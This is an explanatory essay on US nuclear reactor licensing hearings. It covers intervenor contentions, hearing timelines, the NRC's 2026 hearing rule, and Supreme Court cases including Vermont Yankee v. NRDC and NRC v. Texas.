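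US appropriations law bars the NRC from paying intervenors' expenses, even for those who turn out to be right. By contrast, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission runs a participant funding programme that helps members of the public, Indigenous groups and other organizations review documents and take part in its hearings.

A regulator can fund a hydrologist's review of one flood estimate without funding a five-year lawsuit. A careless scheme could still pay people to cause delay, which is the usual objection to funding. The NRC pays its own reviewers largely from fees it charges companies, so the neighbour is the only participant in the flood dispute who has to find new money for an expert.

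### Whether the tests are too strict

The case for strict tests is mostly about cost. Gayed reports NRC estimates that contested cases under the old procedures would cost companies, petitioners and the agency a combined $59.9 million a year. Across 15 proceedings, that is about $4 million each. It makes sense to ask for some evidence before starting such an expensive proceeding. A board that had to hear every fear about a reactor would also have less time for those backed by expert evidence.

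Lawyers for the industry think that even the current tests admit too many contentions. Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) argues that many of the problems with contested hearings are unrelated to any material safety or environmental issue, and that parties have at times fought at length over points with little effect on public health. If so, the problem is partly how boards apply the tests, because a contention is supposed to be material before anyone litigates it.

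The main opposing argument is that a petitioner needs facts, and usually an expert, to get a contention admitted, but the company has to disclose its documents only after the board has admitted one. She therefore has to find a flaw using the public application, without the internal papers that might have pointed her to it. In an ordinary lawsuit, a plaintiff with a plausible claim can demand documents first and hire most of her experts later.

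In the NRC's defense, a reactor application is a long and detailed public document, and few defendants in a lawsuit publish anything like it. Petitioners can also add a contention later if they learn something new. According to the law firm Pillsbury, they must show that the information was not available before, that it differs materially from what was, and that they acted promptly. A late contention could rest on a second flood study revealed in the company's disclosures, for example, but only someone who has already had a contention admitted receives those disclosures.

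In March 2026 the NRC proposed requiring more evidence at the start of a case. Companies would have had to answer each proposed contention with evidence on whether it was correct, and petitioners could have replied with more evidence of their own. Boards would also have ruled on standing separately and earlier. Gayed reports that the final rule dropped the separate round on standing and the demand for more early evidence, and left the standard for admitting contentions unchanged. But it shortened the time for requesting a hearing in simpler cases. Morgan Lewis' *Up & Atom* predicts that the new deadlines will require more effort early in a case, when groups without a lawyer or an expert are least able to provide it.

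## How long nuclear hearings take and what they have changed

The usual complaint about intervenors is that they delay reactors. Testing this requires separating how long a hearing lasts from how long it delays the licence, because the two can differ by years.

### How long contested cases last

The NRC's old model schedule allowed about nine months for the evidentiary phase, from the event that triggers it (usually the end of the staff's review) to the board's initial decision. The schedule was not binding, and boards often overran it. When the NRC proposed new procedures in March 2026, it wrote that cases "sometimes" went well past the milestones. According to Gayed, the agency went further in the final rule that autumn, writing that the phase had taken substantially longer than nine months on average.

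Other descriptions cover the whole case, not just that phase. In a press release about the proposal, the NRC (2026) said that its adjudications had historically run "well past" 12 to 18 months. *NRC looks to streamline hearing timelines under new rule* (2026), a report in the trade magazine Nuclear News, limits that claim to "some" past cases. Newsroom America reports that hearings often took years.

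A case can last three years even though the judges work on it for only part of that time. Under the old procedures, a board might admit a contention within a few months and then wait a year or more for the staff to finish their review. Most proceedings that draw a hearing request end without an evidentiary hearing, because the board refuses the request or the dispute ends some other way.

Even the shorter cases cost money. The NRC estimated that each proceeding under the old procedures took the company alone 3,925 hours of work, or roughly two people working full time for a year.

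### When a hearing delays a reactor

In project management, the "critical path" is the chain of tasks that determines when a project finishes. Shortening a task on that path brings the finish date forward, while shortening any other task saves effort but doesn't change the date.

Suppose the staff need 18 months to review the reactor near our neighbour's house, and the board needs nine months to decide her flood contention. If the board waits for the staff to finish, the company gets its licence after 27 months at the earliest, and the hearing has delayed it by nine months. If the board starts in month six and finishes in month 15, the hearing doesn't delay the licence, though everyone's legal fees are the same.

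Boards generally did wait to hold evidentiary hearings. When a dispute over a new reactor reached one, critics are right that it added time, and most of the hearing phase probably lengthened the licensing process. But a neighbour who objected had to file her contention early, and the NRC's own rules then postponed the hearing. Much of the delay that people blame on intervenors therefore came from the order in which the agency did its work.

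That order made some sense, because the staff's conclusions are important evidence and a board that starts early may spend months on a design that the staff are about to make the company change. Companies also cause some of the delay by revising their applications, which gives opponents new things to dispute.

For some licences, the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to finish the hearing before acting on the application. For others, the agency can act while the hearing continues, so a long hearing does not necessarily delay the decision.

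Judging how much intervenors affected a particular plant, such as Shoreham in New York or Seabrook in New Hampshire, requires separating the hearing from other causes of delay. A county may refuse to help plan an evacuation, new safety rules after an accident elsewhere may force the company to rebuild part of the plant, or the company may run short of money as demand for electricity falls. If an 18-month hearing takes place during two years of rebuilding, ending the hearing early would not open the plant any sooner. Adding the two periods together would count the same 18 months twice.

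A delay also costs the company more after construction than before it. A year's delay at either point postpones the plant's income by a year, but after construction the company also pays interest for that year on nearly everything it borrowed to build the plant. This is the main reason companies like the combined licence.

### Whether hearings make reactors safer

The effect of hearings on safety is harder to measure. The NRC calls contested hearings "integral" to its decisions in those cases, while Orrick doubts that many of the disputes matter to safety.

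A refused licence would be the most visible result of a hearing, but refusals are a poor measure of what hearings change. Suppose a board refuses an operating licence because the company cannot show that a contractor inspected the plant's wiring properly. The company spends nine months reinspecting the wiring, finds little wrong and gets its licence. The intervenors say that nobody knew the wiring was sound until the board insisted on checking. The company says it paid nine months of interest to confirm what it already believed. Who is right depends on how likely bad wiring was before the inspection, and the good result does not settle that.

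Smaller changes are probably more common than refusals, and harder to trace. The company might raise its emergency pumps to settle the neighbour's contention, or supply a missing analysis so that the contention no longer applies. An NRC reviewer might read her petition and ask the company the same question. In each case she would have affected the plant without a board decision in her favour.

Counting licence conditions could also overstate the effect of hearings, because a board might impose a condition that the staff were going to demand anyway. A fair study would compare how much designs changed during review in similar contested and uncontested applications. This would be difficult for large new reactors, because people contest nearly all of them, which leaves almost no uncontested applications for comparison. Licence renewals would be easier to study this way, since people contest many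 but not all of them.

The timing of a hearing probably affects its value for safety as well as its cost. If a board finds in month ten that the flood estimate is too low, the staff can use that finding in the rest of their review and the company can change a drawing. If the board finds this after the review, the company and the staff both have a reason to defend what they have already done. But an early hearing requires the neighbour to make her case before she can read the staff's safety conclusions.

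### Deadlines from Congress and the President

The NRC now has little choice but to start hearings earlier. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which is meant to speed up nuclear licensing and sets time limits for certain combined licences. In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 set a shorter limit for a much wider group of applications.

| | ADVANCE Act | Executive Order 14300 |
|---|---|---|
| New reactors covered | Mainly those using an approved design at or next to an existing reactor site | Any type |
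| Safety and environmental reviews | Within 18 months of docketing | Within the overall limit |
| Hearings | Within 24 months of docketing | Within the overall limit |
| Final decision | Within 25 months of docketing | Within 18 months |

The order also gives the NRC one year to decide whether an existing reactor may continue operating, and requires it to set shorter deadlines for particular reactor types where appropriate.

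If the staff use their full 18 months, the ADVANCE Act leaves six months for a hearing. The old model schedule allowed nine, and boards often needed more. The executive order would leave no time. The NRC acknowledged that the total time in its existing milestones exceeded the order's limit in most cases "by a significant margin".

Congress gave the NRC 25 months to decide applications that should be among the easiest, those that use a design it has already approved on a site next to a reactor it already knows. The President's order allows 18 months for every new reactor, including types never built before. The two deadlines do not conflict legally, since a decision within 18 months also meets the 25-month limit. But the order leaves the least spare time for unfamiliar designs, where an outside expert seems most likely to find something the staff have missed.

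The NRC interprets the order's 18-month deadline as covering the board's decision on every contested issue, but not any appeal to the Commission. This makes the deadline easier to meet, because the agency can issue the licence while an appeal is pending. The NRC expects to finish many appeals within the 18 months anyway. When it doesn't, the company could be pouring the foundations while the neighbour is still appealing a ruling on flood protection.

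### What the NRC proposed in March 2026

Under its proposed rule, the NRC aimed to complete most contested cases in eight to 14 months, and some simpler ones faster. It wanted to start evidentiary hearings earlier, alongside the staff's review, and to have more evidence in the first filings so that the board would have less to wait for.

An application may change after an early hearing is over, so the NRC designed a schedule that fits two complete hearings, one after the other, within the executive order's limits. The first would deal with contentions filed by the initial deadline, and the second with anything that came up later in the review.

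To stop the process from going on indefinitely, the NRC proposed a "Standard Record Closure Date", generally the day the board would be due to decide the first round of contentions if the hearing started promptly. Anyone who raised a new issue after that date would have to meet the NRC's test for reopening a closed record, as well as the usual tests for a late contention. The NRC intended only critical issues to pass.

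If the company discloses a second flood study before the closure date and it shows higher water, the neighbour can file a new contention, provided she acts promptly. If the study emerges after that date, she also has to persuade the board that the problem is serious enough to reopen the case. This could happen often, because an 18-month staff review may well finish long after the first round of contentions.

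Another provision concerned new contentions filed just before a licence was due. In certain proceedings, filing one was enough to delay the licence, because the agency then had a dispute pending. Under the proposal, a late contention would not count as pending until the board found good cause for its lateness. This seems reasonable, since otherwise even a hopeless contention could delay a licence.

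The NRC estimated that the proposed changes would save companies, the public and the government a total of $51.7 million from 2026 to 2030, or $39.6 million when discounted at 7% a year.

Industry lawyers had long wanted change. The law firm Orrick argued that the hearings had remained formalistic, lengthy and costly in many respects despite several reforms, including the one in 2004. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that wants faster licensing of new reactors, supported both the clear deadlines and keeping the public's opportunity to raise concerns. It asked the Commission to tell boards to apply the tests strictly to contentions filed after the closure date and to exclude any that would not significantly improve the review.

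Early hearings can be hard on intervenors because the three sides do not have equal resources. A company applying for a reactor licence already employs the engineers who wrote the application, and the NRC has its own reviewers. A neighbour who intervenes may have only one hydrologist, who may also have another job. If the board halves everyone's time, she is hurt more than the company or the NRC. She could also have to pay for a second hearing if the company changes its flood estimate after the first.

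The NRC replied that its past experience showed the new deadlines would give parties reasonable time to raise and resolve disputes. It kept the independent licensing boards and gave them considerable freedom to choose the procedure for each dispute. It also planned to reduce the work of disclosing documents, which should help small groups as well as large companies. These are fair points, but a board's freedom to choose a procedure is less useful when it has to finish within a fixed number of days.

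### What the final rule changed

The NRC received 33 distinct comments on the proposal and announced the final rule on 30 October 2026. The rule took effect on 3 December, so no board has yet completed a case under it. Gayed, writing in an investment newsletter that was recommending a nuclear company's shares, gives the details of its three tracks:

| Track | Examples | Time to request a hearing | Board's time to decide contentions | Standard completion date, counted from the hearing notice |
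|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | New reactors without an already approved design | 60 days | 135 days | 262 days |
| Focused | Most licence renewals and amendments that the operator requests | 45 days | 110 days | 217 days |
| Expedited | Some smaller increases in a plant's power | 30 days | Varies | 147 to 162 days |

The completion dates appear to allow for only one round of contentions. The Standard track's 262 days include 60 to request a hearing, 35 for the board to rule on the request and 135 to decide the contentions. The other 32 would be for the company's answer and the petitioner's reply. Gayed also reports that most whole proceedings should finish in 11 to 13.5 months. The extra time probably allows for a second hearing, since another 135 days would bring the total to about 13 months.

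The NRC dropped the demand for early evidence and the separate round on standing, and to compensate it added ten to 20 days to several decision deadlines. Gayed thinks these concessions will make the rule easier to defend in court, because opponents will find it harder to argue that the NRC has excluded petitioners.

Boards can extend their deadlines only in "extraordinary circumstances", but the requirement to start promptly has wider exceptions. A hearing can wait if the staff cannot yet take a position on the contention, or if a party plans to ask the board to dismiss the contention or decide it without a hearing. The staff may have a view on a familiar flood calculation within weeks, but they may need most of the review to form one on a new kind of fuel, and the hearing could then delay the licensing decision again.

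The final rule also makes hearings less formal. Boards no longer have to hold oral hearings by default, and a party has 20 days instead of 25 to ask the Commission to review a decision. Disputes over uranium enrichment plants move from the formal trial-type procedure to the simpler one that boards use for reactors. The NRC has long accepted that the Atomic Energy Act requires more formality for enrichment plants, so this change may be easier to challenge than the rest. In its defence, the agency could cite the First Circuit's 2004 ruling that the simpler procedure met the standard for formal hearings.

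The estimated savings rose to $67.4 million over five years, of which companies would get $33.1 million. Part of the increase may come from dropping the demand for early evidence, which would have required longer first filings. The NRC expects annual spending on contested cases to fall from $59.9 million to $46.5 million, which would save about $67 million over five full years. The total therefore looks slightly high, because the agency seems to have counted a whole year of savings for 2026, when the rule was in force for only the last four weeks.

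The direct savings, about $900,000 for each of the 15 expected proceedings, are small for a company building a reactor. An earlier licence would be worth much more. About five cases a year reach an evidentiary hearing, a phase the NRC expects to take about 3.5 to 4.5 months. If all of it runs alongside the staff's review, it should no longer delay the licence.

The rule will make less difference to the many applications that nobody disputes. The NRC expects 31 applications by 2032 to raise the power of existing reactors, 12 of them from one company, Constellation. These are licence amendments, which people rarely contest, so most will have no hearing to shorten.

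## Why courts cannot add hearing procedures: Vermont Yankee v. NRDC

Opponents of the NRC's 2026 hearing rule could sue, arguing that the agency broke a statute or gave poor reasons, but they would probably lose if they argued only that a fairer hearing was possible. Since the Supreme Court's unanimous decision in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (Rehnquist, 1978), federal judges have had almost no power to make an agency use procedures that the law does not already require.

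### The Vermont licence and the fuel-cycle rule

In December 1967, the Vermont Yankee company got a permit to build a reactor in Vernon, on the Connecticut River. Only one environmental group had tried to join the permit case (Metzger 2005, *The Story of Vermont Yankee*). When the company applied for an operating licence, seven groups intervened, including the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental law group.

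Their main objection was nuclear waste. Spent reactor fuel contains plutonium and other materials that can stay dangerous for between 600 and hundreds of thousands of years. The groups argued that the National Environmental Policy Act required the Atomic Energy Commission to consider the effects of reprocessing and storing this waste before licensing the reactor. The licensing board refused to hear the issue. In June 1972 an appeal board upheld that refusal, reasoning that nobody could know which reprocessing plants would take the fuel over the next 40 years. It thought the agency should examine those plants when their owners applied for licences.

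Intervenors kept raising the same question in other cases, so in November 1972 the agency began a rulemaking to settle it for all reactors of this type. One option was to ignore the effects of reprocessing and disposal. The other was to put fixed figures in a table, known as Table S-3, and use them in weighing each reactor's costs and benefits. For a year's supply of fuel, for example, the table listed 63 acres of land in temporary use and 4.6 acres committed permanently.

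Once the question moved from licensing cases to a rulemaking, opponents were no longer entitled to cross-examine witnesses, as intervenors in licensing hearings could at the time. In an ordinary rulemaking, the Administrative Procedure Act requires only public notice, a chance to submit written comments, and a short explanation of the final rule.

The agency offered more than that. It published its staff's study and background documents in advance, and held a hearing at which people could speak and bring lawyers. A three-member board could question the speakers, and the record stayed open for 30 days after the hearing. But the agency refused to allow discovery or cross-examination, and participants could not suggest questions for the board.

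The agency had a practical reason to refuse. A recent rulemaking on emergency cooling systems, in which it had allowed cross-examination, had taken more than 100 days of hearings. The fuel-cycle hearing, in February 1973, took two days. The cooling hearings had convinced the opponents that only discovery and cross-examination would bring out the doubts of lower-level staff, which senior officials left out of their testimony. But the opponents mostly did not identify which testimony they needed to probe.

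### The evidence on waste

The staff's study did not originally discuss how to dispose of the most dangerous waste. Nearly all the evidence on that came from a 20-page statement given at the hearing by Frank Pittman, the head of the agency's waste division. He proposed to seal the waste in canisters and keep them in pools of water in a surface warehouse for up to 100 years. Meanwhile the government would develop a permanent site, probably in underground salt beds.

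If the cooling failed, the waste could eventually melt. Pittman called this "incredible". He argued that the water would take at least 16 hours to start boiling, that the operators would have about a week to stop it from boiling away, and that the waste would not begin to melt for another day. The argument has substance, but he cited no studies to support it and did not describe the repairs the operators would make.

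He was even vaguer about the permanent site. He thought salt beds would very probably prove acceptable within 10 to 15 years. He did not mention the problems at the agency's previous choice, a salt site in Lyons, Kansas, where old drill holes and a neighbouring mine might have let radioactive waste escape. The hearing board asked him about the warehouse but did not press him for details of the permanent site.

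In April 1974 the agency adopted the table. It had concluded that the environmental effects of the whole fuel cycle were "relatively insignificant", and it barred further discussion of them in individual cases. For the same reason, it saw no need to reopen Vermont Yankee's licence.

### Bazelon's case for more searching procedure

NRDC and its allies challenged both the rule and the licence. In 1976 the appeals court in Washington set aside the parts of the rule on reprocessing and waste, and sent the licence back to the agency. Bazelon (1976) wrote the court's opinion in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* and described Pittman's account of the warehouse as "vague, but glowing".

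Bazelon thought that the more uncertain a prediction was, the more thoroughly the agency had to explore the uncertainty in public, and that the court's job was to check that it had. He did not claim that Pittman was wrong. A judge cannot tell whether a salt bed will hold plutonium for 250,000 years. Other scientists may be able to, but only if the agency publishes its evidence and someone can probe it.

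He listed ways to do this, including informal meetings between staff and intervenors, outside technical committees, limited cross-examination, and funding intervenors' own research. He declined to choose among them, and added that the existing procedures might be enough if the agency used them more carefully.

In a separate statement, Bazelon argued that judges interfere less when they look at how an agency reached a technical decision than when they try to master the science. But Harold Leventhal, a judge on the same court, had argued in earlier cases that judges had to learn enough of the science to tell whether the agency was being reasonable, because otherwise their approval would mean nothing.

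Judge Tamm, who heard Vermont Yankee with Bazelon, agreed that the evidence on waste was too thin but thought more procedure was the wrong remedy. He wanted the agency to produce the documents behind Pittman's conclusions, and thought the court should strike down the rule if it couldn't. He compared Bazelon's list of procedures to a multiple-choice test where the answer might be "all of the above" or "none of the above". He predicted that the agency would add some unfavourable studies to the record, cite favourable ones against them, and reach the same conclusion.

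### The intervenors at Midland

The Supreme Court decided Vermont Yankee together with *Consumers Power Co. v. Aeschliman*, a case about two reactors planned for Midland, Michigan. Most residents wanted the plant. Mary Sinclair organized a local group against it, and her children were harassed at school and her mailbox was bombed. According to Metzger, the group's lawyer, Myron Cherry, tried to prolong licensing cases as much as possible to make them expensive for the companies.

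The group and its allies, known together as Saginaw, submitted 119 environmental contentions. Seventeen were about energy conservation, which might have made the new plant unnecessary. Saginaw then stayed away from the 1972 hearings on environmental issues and presented no evidence on conservation. Cherry blamed the absence on a clash with the cooling hearings. The licensing board declined to judge whether people were using electricity for "proper" purposes, and the company got its permit.

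In November 1973 the agency ruled in another case that boards should not exclude all evidence on conservation from the start. Saginaw asked it to reopen the Midland case. The agency refused, saying that intervenors first had to offer enough to make "reasonable minds" want to inquire further. The appeals court thought this put too much of the burden on intervenors, and that the agency should have made its own preliminary investigation once Saginaw had drawn attention to conservation.

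The Supreme Court disagreed. Rehnquist wrote that intervenors must take part in a way that tells the agency what they want it to examine. They cannot make only obscure references to an issue and then ask a court to undo the decision because the agency overlooked it. He also judged the board by what it knew in 1972, before the oil shortages of 1973 made conservation a serious topic in government.

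The appeals court also objected that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had mentioned "other problems" with large reactors without explaining them. The court thought the board should have asked the committee for an explanation that ordinary people could understand. The committee had discussed these problems in earlier public reports, and no member of the public had asked for the explanation. Rehnquist wrote that it "borders on the Kafkaesque" to undo seven years of work for this reason.

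The agency's test treats Saginaw, which had a paid lawyer and chose not to turn up, the same as a group that files contentions without evidence because it cannot afford an expert. The decision also left the NRC free to demand even more support from intervenors later, as its rules on contentions now do.

### What the Supreme Court decided about procedure

NRDC argued that the Administrative Procedure Act sets only a minimum for rulemaking, so courts could require more procedures when a rule was especially complex or important. Rehnquist agreed that the Act sets a minimum for agencies, which can hold hearings or allow cross-examination whenever they think it would help. But he held that courts can enforce the procedures the statute requires and can almost never add to them.

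His first reason was that agencies need to know what the law requires of them. If judges could demand whatever procedure seemed best for each rule, agencies could not predict which procedures a court would accept. The safe choice would be to hold a full trial every time, which would eliminate the advantages of informal rulemaking.

Judges would also be choosing procedures with hindsight. An agency must design its hearing before anyone testifies, whereas the appeals court already knew that Pittman's evidence had turned out weak. In informal rulemaking, an agency can also rely on material from outside the hearing, so a thin transcript doesn't prove that a rule lacks support.

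Rehnquist's last reason was that the decision to use nuclear power belonged to Congress, which had chosen to try it and had given the courts a limited role in reviewing reactors. Judges who doubted that choice could not reopen it by finding fault with the agency's procedures.

The point about hindsight is persuasive, but the prediction of endless trials is less certain. Bazelon had cited research by Stephen Williams on what happened after litigants won on appeal the right to cross-examine. In most cases they never used it, and accepted written explanations or informal meetings with staff instead. But Williams studied what litigants did after they had won, and agencies might have behaved more cautiously beforehand to avoid losing.

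Rehnquist may also have misread the decision he was reversing. *Vermont Yankee and the Evolution of Administrative Procedure* (McGinley, 1979) points out that Bazelon expressly refused to dictate any procedure and found the record inadequate. NRDC made the same argument to the Supreme Court. But soon after Bazelon's decision, NRDC had sent the NRC more than 13 pages of procedures, including cross-examination, that it considered necessary to comply with the ruling. If even NRDC, the winning party, read the opinion as a demand for more procedure, an agency could reasonably have read it that way too.

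### What courts can still review

After Vermont Yankee, courts can still enforce hearing rights that Congress has put in a statute. In 1984, for example, the appeals court enforced section 189a against the NRC in the Union of Concerned Scientists case.

The Constitution can also require more than the statute does. Rehnquist noted that this might happen when an agency's decision singles out a very small number of people for individual reasons. He also allowed an exception for "extremely compelling circumstances" but didn't describe any. He didn't decide whether a court could step in if an agency abandoned a long-standing procedure with no justification at all. NRDC had found three earlier rulemakings that it said included cross-examination, but he thought these were departures from the agency's normal practice.

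Courts can still review an agency's reasons. The Supreme Court sent the case back without upholding the fuel-cycle rule, so that the appeals court could decide whether the evidence supported it. The Court said the judges were free to agree with Tamm.

Suppose the NRC used a rule to set the flood level for every reactor site on a river, after inviting only written comments. Our neighbour could not get a court to order cross-examination of the agency's hydrologist, but she could ask the court to strike down the rule because the agency had ignored her evidence of the 1913 flood. If she won, the agency would have to address that evidence, though it could decide how and might set the same flood level again.

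### The same table in 1983

While the 1974 rule was still in court, the NRC replaced it, first with an interim rule and then with a final one in 1979. The final table still assumed that no radioactivity would escape from a permanent waste site after the government sealed it. This time the NRC admitted that the assumption was uncertain, since water might get in and carry waste out. It called the evidence that it would find a suitable site "tentative but favorable".

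In April 1982 the appeals court struck the table down again, this time under the National Environmental Policy Act, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. NRC* (1982). The main problem was that licensing boards could not take the uncertainty into account. The court reasoned that the agency should not keep the uncertainty out of a particular reactor's case if it might tip the balance against that reactor.

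The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision too. O'Connor (1983), in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, agreed that significant environmental risks must be able to affect a licensing decision. But the NRC could consider a risk once, for all reactors, and conclude that it was too small to change the result in any individual case. The Court had to decide whether the agency had good enough reasons for that conclusion.

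She thought it did under arbitrary-and-capricious review, for three reasons. The NRC had made the assumption only for use in licensing decisions, and was not choosing a waste site. The assumption was also just one line in a table that was cautious elsewhere. For instance, the NRC assumed in the table that all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape before the site was sealed, which helped to offset any optimism about what happened afterwards. Finally, the NRC was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where judges should generally be most deferential.

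So court review of an agency's reasons does constrain the agency, but only mildly. The numbers in the three versions of the table were similar, much as Tamm had predicted, but the explanation improved. In 1974 the public had little more than Pittman's assurances about long-term storage, and by 1979 it had staff studies of how a site might fail and how contaminated water would spread. The final rule also let people raise health effects in individual licensing cases, which the original rule had not clearly allowed.

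Bazelon would probably have counted the better explanation as progress. He wrote in 1976 that even if the decision stayed the same, it would then rest on reasons everyone could see. But the explanation did not solve the waste problem. Metzger observed that nearly 30 years after the 1978 decision, the country still had no long-term site for its most dangerous waste.

### Whether the Court was right

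Many administrative lawyers disliked the 1978 decision. During the 1970s judges had encouraged "hybrid" rulemaking, which added some features of a trial, or at least a fuller exchange of documents, to the basic process of notice and comment. Richard Stewart argued in the Harvard Law Review that year that courts should continue to require such procedures where they would produce a record that judges could properly review. He argued that judges had been able to review decisions only superficially under the Act's minimum requirements.

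Others thought Rehnquist had misread the law. In *The Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Opinion*, Nathanson (1979) argued that Rehnquist had focused on the wrong provisions of the Act, and wanted Congress to amend it to give reviewing courts more authority. Kenneth Culp Davis, who wrote a leading treatise on administrative law, objected that neither of the two precedents Rehnquist relied on had set a maximum on the procedures courts could require.

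Clark Byse defended the decision in the same issue of the Harvard Law Review. According to McGinley, Byse accepted that notice and comment would sometimes produce an inadequate record and that more procedure might then be appropriate, but he thought the agency should decide whether to add it. In his view, a court that found the record inadequate should send the rule back to the agency, and impose procedures itself only as a last resort. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, also wrote about the case that year and took a kinder view of Pittman's testimony than Stewart did.

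McGinley's best evidence against the decision is that Congress wrote much of the judges' hybrid procedure into the Clean Air Act in 1977, which he takes as approval of what they had been doing. But this supports Rehnquist at least as well, since it shows that Congress could add procedures when it wanted them. Still, Congress might have had little to copy if judges had not experimented first.

Byse's argument that agencies should choose their own hearing procedures is the stronger one. An agency can weigh the demands of a longer hearing against its other work, while a court sees only the case in front of it. The weakness in his position is that an agency with something to hide is the least likely to volunteer for cross-examination. A court can send the agency's rule back for a better explanation, but without cross-examination the judges may never learn about a doubt that a junior engineer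 kept to himself.

The decision changed less in practice than its language suggests. Lower courts kept asking for more procedure, but presented their demands as readings of the Act. For example, they could treat the duty to give notice as a duty to publish the data behind a proposed rule. Agencies also produced much longer records and explanations so that their reasons would survive judicial review. Metzger thinks the results were mixed at best, because agencies had less incentive to try new kinds of hearing and judges had to look harder at technical questions they were often poorly equipped to answer.

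### How the Court has used the case since

The 1978 *Vermont Yankee* ruling on procedure was about rulemaking, whereas licensing is adjudication. The Supreme Court extended the same principle to informal adjudication in *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV Corp.* (1990). In that case, a lower court had faulted a pension agency for not giving a company enough chance to respond, although no statute required the agency to do more.

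The Court has continued to enforce the principle. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), it rejected a requirement that the appeals court in Washington had invented, under which agencies had to invite comments before changing a settled interpretation of their own regulations. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), it held that judges cannot strike down a rule on the ground that the agency failed to keep an open mind about comments, because the Act contains no such test.

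The Court moved further towards deference in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a railway in Utah, when it told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how much an environmental review should cover. An intervenor who thinks the NRC left something out of such a review now has a harder case to make than NRDC did in 1976.

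## Who may challenge a reactor licence in court: NRC v. Texas

A court can examine the NRC's reasons only if someone with the right to sue brings a case. For NRC licences, that right comes from the Hobbs Act, a 1950 statute that gives any "party aggrieved" by a final order 60 days to ask a federal court of appeals to review it. The challenger can file in the appeals court that covers its home area or in the D.C. Circuit in Washington.

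The important word is "party", which is narrower than "person", the word the Administrative Procedure Act uses for those who may sue when aggrieved. Whether the neighbour with the flood estimate is a party depends on what she did at the NRC, possibly years before the agency issued the licence.

In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court settled what an outsider must do to be able to challenge a licence in court. The case was about a storage site for spent fuel, but the same answer applies to reactors because section 189a covers both kinds of licence.

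### The storage site in Andrews County

Most US spent fuel is still at the plants that used it, because the government suspended its plan for a permanent underground site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. In 2016 a company applied to store some of the fuel temporarily in Andrews County, West Texas. It paused the application, then revived it in 2018 through a partnership called Interim Storage Partners (ISP). ISP wanted a renewable 40-year licence to keep at least 5,000 metric tons of fuel in casks on concrete pads, and might later have expanded to 40,000.

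Texas seemed willing at first to host a storage site. Ho (2023), in *Texas v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, recounts that Governor Rick Perry wrote in support of one and the county passed a resolution in favour. Perry's successor, Greg Abbott, firmly opposed it. The site is in the Permian Basin, a huge oilfield, and Abbott warned that an accident or a terrorist attack there could harm the whole country. He and a state environmental agency sent the NRC comments on its draft environmental review, which came out in May 2020, but Texas never asked to intervene.

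Fasken Land and Minerals, which grazes cattle and runs oil and gas wells in the area, asked to intervene. It filed five contentions on time, and the licensing board rejected them all. It then tried to add a late contention and reopen the record, but failed at both. Yeatman (2025), in *What the Court got wrong in NRC v. Texas*, counts 11 would-be intervenors in the case and says the NRC turned them all away.

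Fasken then appealed to the D.C. Circuit, but challenged only the rulings on its late contention and on reopening the record. In *Don't Waste Michigan v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2023), the court rejected both challenges in a single paragraph, mainly because Fasken had not shown good cause for filing late.

By then the NRC had issued the licence, in September 2021, a few days after Texas passed a law against storing such waste anywhere in the state except at reactors. Texas and Fasken asked the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, to set the licence aside. They argued that Congress had never given the NRC the power to license a private storage site away from a reactor. Fasken had not raised this objection in its petition to intervene, nor had Texas in its comments.

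The Fifth Circuit agreed with them and vacated the licence in August 2023. Ho, who wrote the opinion, easily found that both had something at stake, Texas because the licence conflicted with its new law, and Fasken because some landowners on its side had property within four miles of the site. To get past the requirement that a challenger be a "party", the court relied on an exception in its own precedents that let a non-party sue if an agency had acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its legal powers.

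According to Kriha, Craddock and Hill (2025), in *U.S. Supreme Court Decides Nuclear Regulatory Commission Procedural Issue*, four other appeals courts disagreed with the Fifth Circuit about that exception, including one that had heard a challenge to the same licence. In March 2024 the Fifth Circuit voted nine to seven against rehearing the case. An opinion supporting that decision added that courts should read "party" flexibly, since submitting a written comment already makes someone a party to a rulemaking.

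### Why commenting was not enough

On 18 June 2025 the Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit by six votes to three. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, found that neither Texas nor Fasken had been a party to the licensing case.

Texas and Fasken had argued that they were parties because dictionaries define a party as a participant, and they had participated. Kavanaugh relied instead on section 189a, which tells the NRC to "admit" an affected person "as a party" once that person requests a hearing. A person is not a party until the NRC admits them. He compared a commenter to someone who files a friend-of-the-court brief in a lawsuit. The judges may read the brief carefully, but its author cannot appeal if they ignore it.

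The Court accepted that commenting on a proposed rule can be enough to let someone challenge the rule in court, because rulemakings usually have no procedure for admitting parties. Texas wanted the same standard for every kind of decision under the Hobbs Act, but the Court refused. A group that commented on the NRC's 2026 hearing rule could therefore probably challenge that rule in court, but a comment on one reactor, however careful, would not let the group challenge the reactor's licence.

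Fasken did try to intervene, and it argued that the NRC was wrong to refuse because the agency's rules on contentions demanded more than section 189a allows. Kavanaugh replied that Fasken should have made that argument in the D.C. Circuit, where it had claimed only that it satisfied the rules. After losing there, Fasken had not asked the full court or the Supreme Court to take the case. The same rule applies in ordinary lawsuits, where someone the trial judge will not admit as a party can appeal that refusal but cannot appeal the final judgment unless the refusal is reversed first.

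### Claims that an agency exceeded its powers

The Supreme Court also rejected the Fifth Circuit's exception. In *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958), the Supreme Court had allowed an unusual suit against the National Labor Relations Board, which had put professional employees in a bargaining unit with other workers without the vote that the law required. The Board's statute specifically forbade this, and the ordinary routes to court were unavailable. Later decisions limited the exception to cases where the agency acts entirely outside its powers and breaks a specific prohibition, and the challenger has no other adequate way to get judicial review.

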